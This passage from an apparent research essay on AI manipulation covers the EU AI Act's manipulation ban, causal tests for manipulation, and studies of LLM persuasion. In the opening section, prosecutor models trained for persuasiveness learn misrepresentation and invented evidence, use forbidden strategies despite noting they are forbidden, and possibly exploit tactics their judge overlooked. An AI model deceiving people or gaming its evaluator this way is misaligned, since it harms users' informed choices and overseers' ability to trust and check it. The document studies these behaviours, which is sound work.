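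The reward helps explain this. Misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief, but logical argument was also associated with these changes. The reward therefore did not favor the legitimate methods.

Before training, describing the allowed and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced the use of misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. The benefit faded as training went on. In some cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it anyway.

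The best results came from combining three measures: these instructions, examples of clean arguments written by a stronger model, and a penalty for each misaligned strategy. Together they cut the number of misaligned strategies by 72% in the smaller model and 60.5% in the larger. The prosecutors still became more persuasive during training, but less so than without the penalty. The penalty worked better against coercive strategies than against distortive ones.

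The same language model imposed the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to use tactics it overlooked. It also played the juror, and human jurors might respond differently. These experiments do not show whether people would find the retrained prosecutors less manipulative.

### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system only if the system meets conditions of three kinds:

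1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distorted decision.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
3. **Harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

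The frightening adviser may well meet the first two conditions. Its stories use the patient's fear, leave her badly informed about A and lead her to a choice she would not have made. But she ends up with the right treatment, so the adviser does not meet the third condition unless the fear itself seriously harms her. The adviser on commission tells the same stories even when A suits the patient, and taking the wrong treatment could easily cause her significant harm.

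Akbulut and colleagues consider this too narrow for testing models before release, because it leaves out harm in the process. They also point out that researchers could not ethically cause significant harm in an experiment to measure it. Legislators have reasons to be more cautious, since a ban on every manipulative technique, harmful or not, would require courts to decide whether much ordinary advertising is manipulative.

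The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the further requirement that they be used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour". A company can therefore break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's decision, and the Act's recitals add that it need not have intended the harm.

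This rule does not depend on whether a system has an incentive to influence users. A recommender that gains by changing users' opinions breaks the rule only if it also uses a prohibited technique and significant harm is likely. A system that gains nothing from its influence can still meet all the conditions. However, a training objective that rewards a system for changing users could be useful evidence of what its developers intended.

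The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the prohibition, place lawful persuasion outside it and describe persuasion as transparent and respectful of a person's autonomy. The informing adviser, who shows the patient her own test result, fits that description. The description also again raises the questions of how much an adviser must disclose and which appeals to emotion respect the patient's autonomy.

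### Which criteria a causal test could replace

Part of the second condition is already causal. It requires that people took a decision they would not have taken without the technique, which is a counterfactual claim.

An experiment can establish that an AI system changed people's choices more easily for a group than for an individual. Suppose 30% of people choose a risky fund without talking to the system and 50% choose it after talking to it. The system must have led at least 20 people in every 100 to choose the fund. If it also put off some people who would have chosen the fund, it led more than 20 to choose it, possibly all 50. Researchers need further assumptions to narrow this range, such as that the system never put anyone off.

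Causal tests could also provide evidence about the system's aim. Investigators could check whether the system stops frightening users once they are certain to buy the product anyway, as in the tests of intention on GPT-4. The manipulative technique and the impaired ability to decide are the hardest parts to replace with causal tests. Two candidate tests from earlier sections are whether an influence survives disclosure and whether its result depends on the facts.

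*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the disclosure test. In it, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics, explained how they worked and described the model's possible aim. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim than those of participants without the interface.

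This is good evidence that much of the model's influence depended on people not noticing it. It does not give us a test for manipulation, because everyone talked to a manipulative model, and warnings might also have made people distrust an honest adviser. The interface identified tactics from a list of 17, which included flattery and appeals to authority, so it relied on the kind of judgement a structural test should replace. A better test would include honest advisers and disclose the same things about all of them, such as each one's goal and how it chose its messages.

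Costello and colleagues' experiments come close to testing whether beliefs follow the facts. They varied whether the model argued for or against conspiracy theories, while the truth about each theory stayed the same. If the theories were false and participants' beliefs followed the facts, arguing for the theories should have been much less effective than arguing against them.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Advantage of arguing against |
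|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | −1.6 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

With the first two versions, the model's instructions almost entirely determined which way beliefs moved. Requiring accuracy made beliefs depend more on the facts, though the model could still mislead people. I think the last column is a better guide to whether a system persuades legitimately than either of the two before it, because a large effect is welcome if it would disappear when the system was wrong.

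The comparison assesses a way of persuading people across many conversations and cannot pick out the manipulative ones. A model that argues against conspiracy theories with sound evidence would get the same poor score as a dishonest one, just as an honest doctor would fail a test that ignored honesty. The comparison also requires researchers to know which theories are false, and Costello and colleagues accept that some conspiracy theories are true. On many of the 707 political issues, people disagree about values as well as facts, so there may be no correct answer.

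Using Akbulut and colleagues' invented supplements would avoid part of this problem, because the researchers could decide the facts about them. The model would promote the better supplement in one version of the study and the worse one in another. A tactic would fail the test if it led equally many people to choose the promoted supplement in both versions. But the researchers would still have to say what makes a supplement better for someone who would accept a groggy morning in return for falling asleep quickly.
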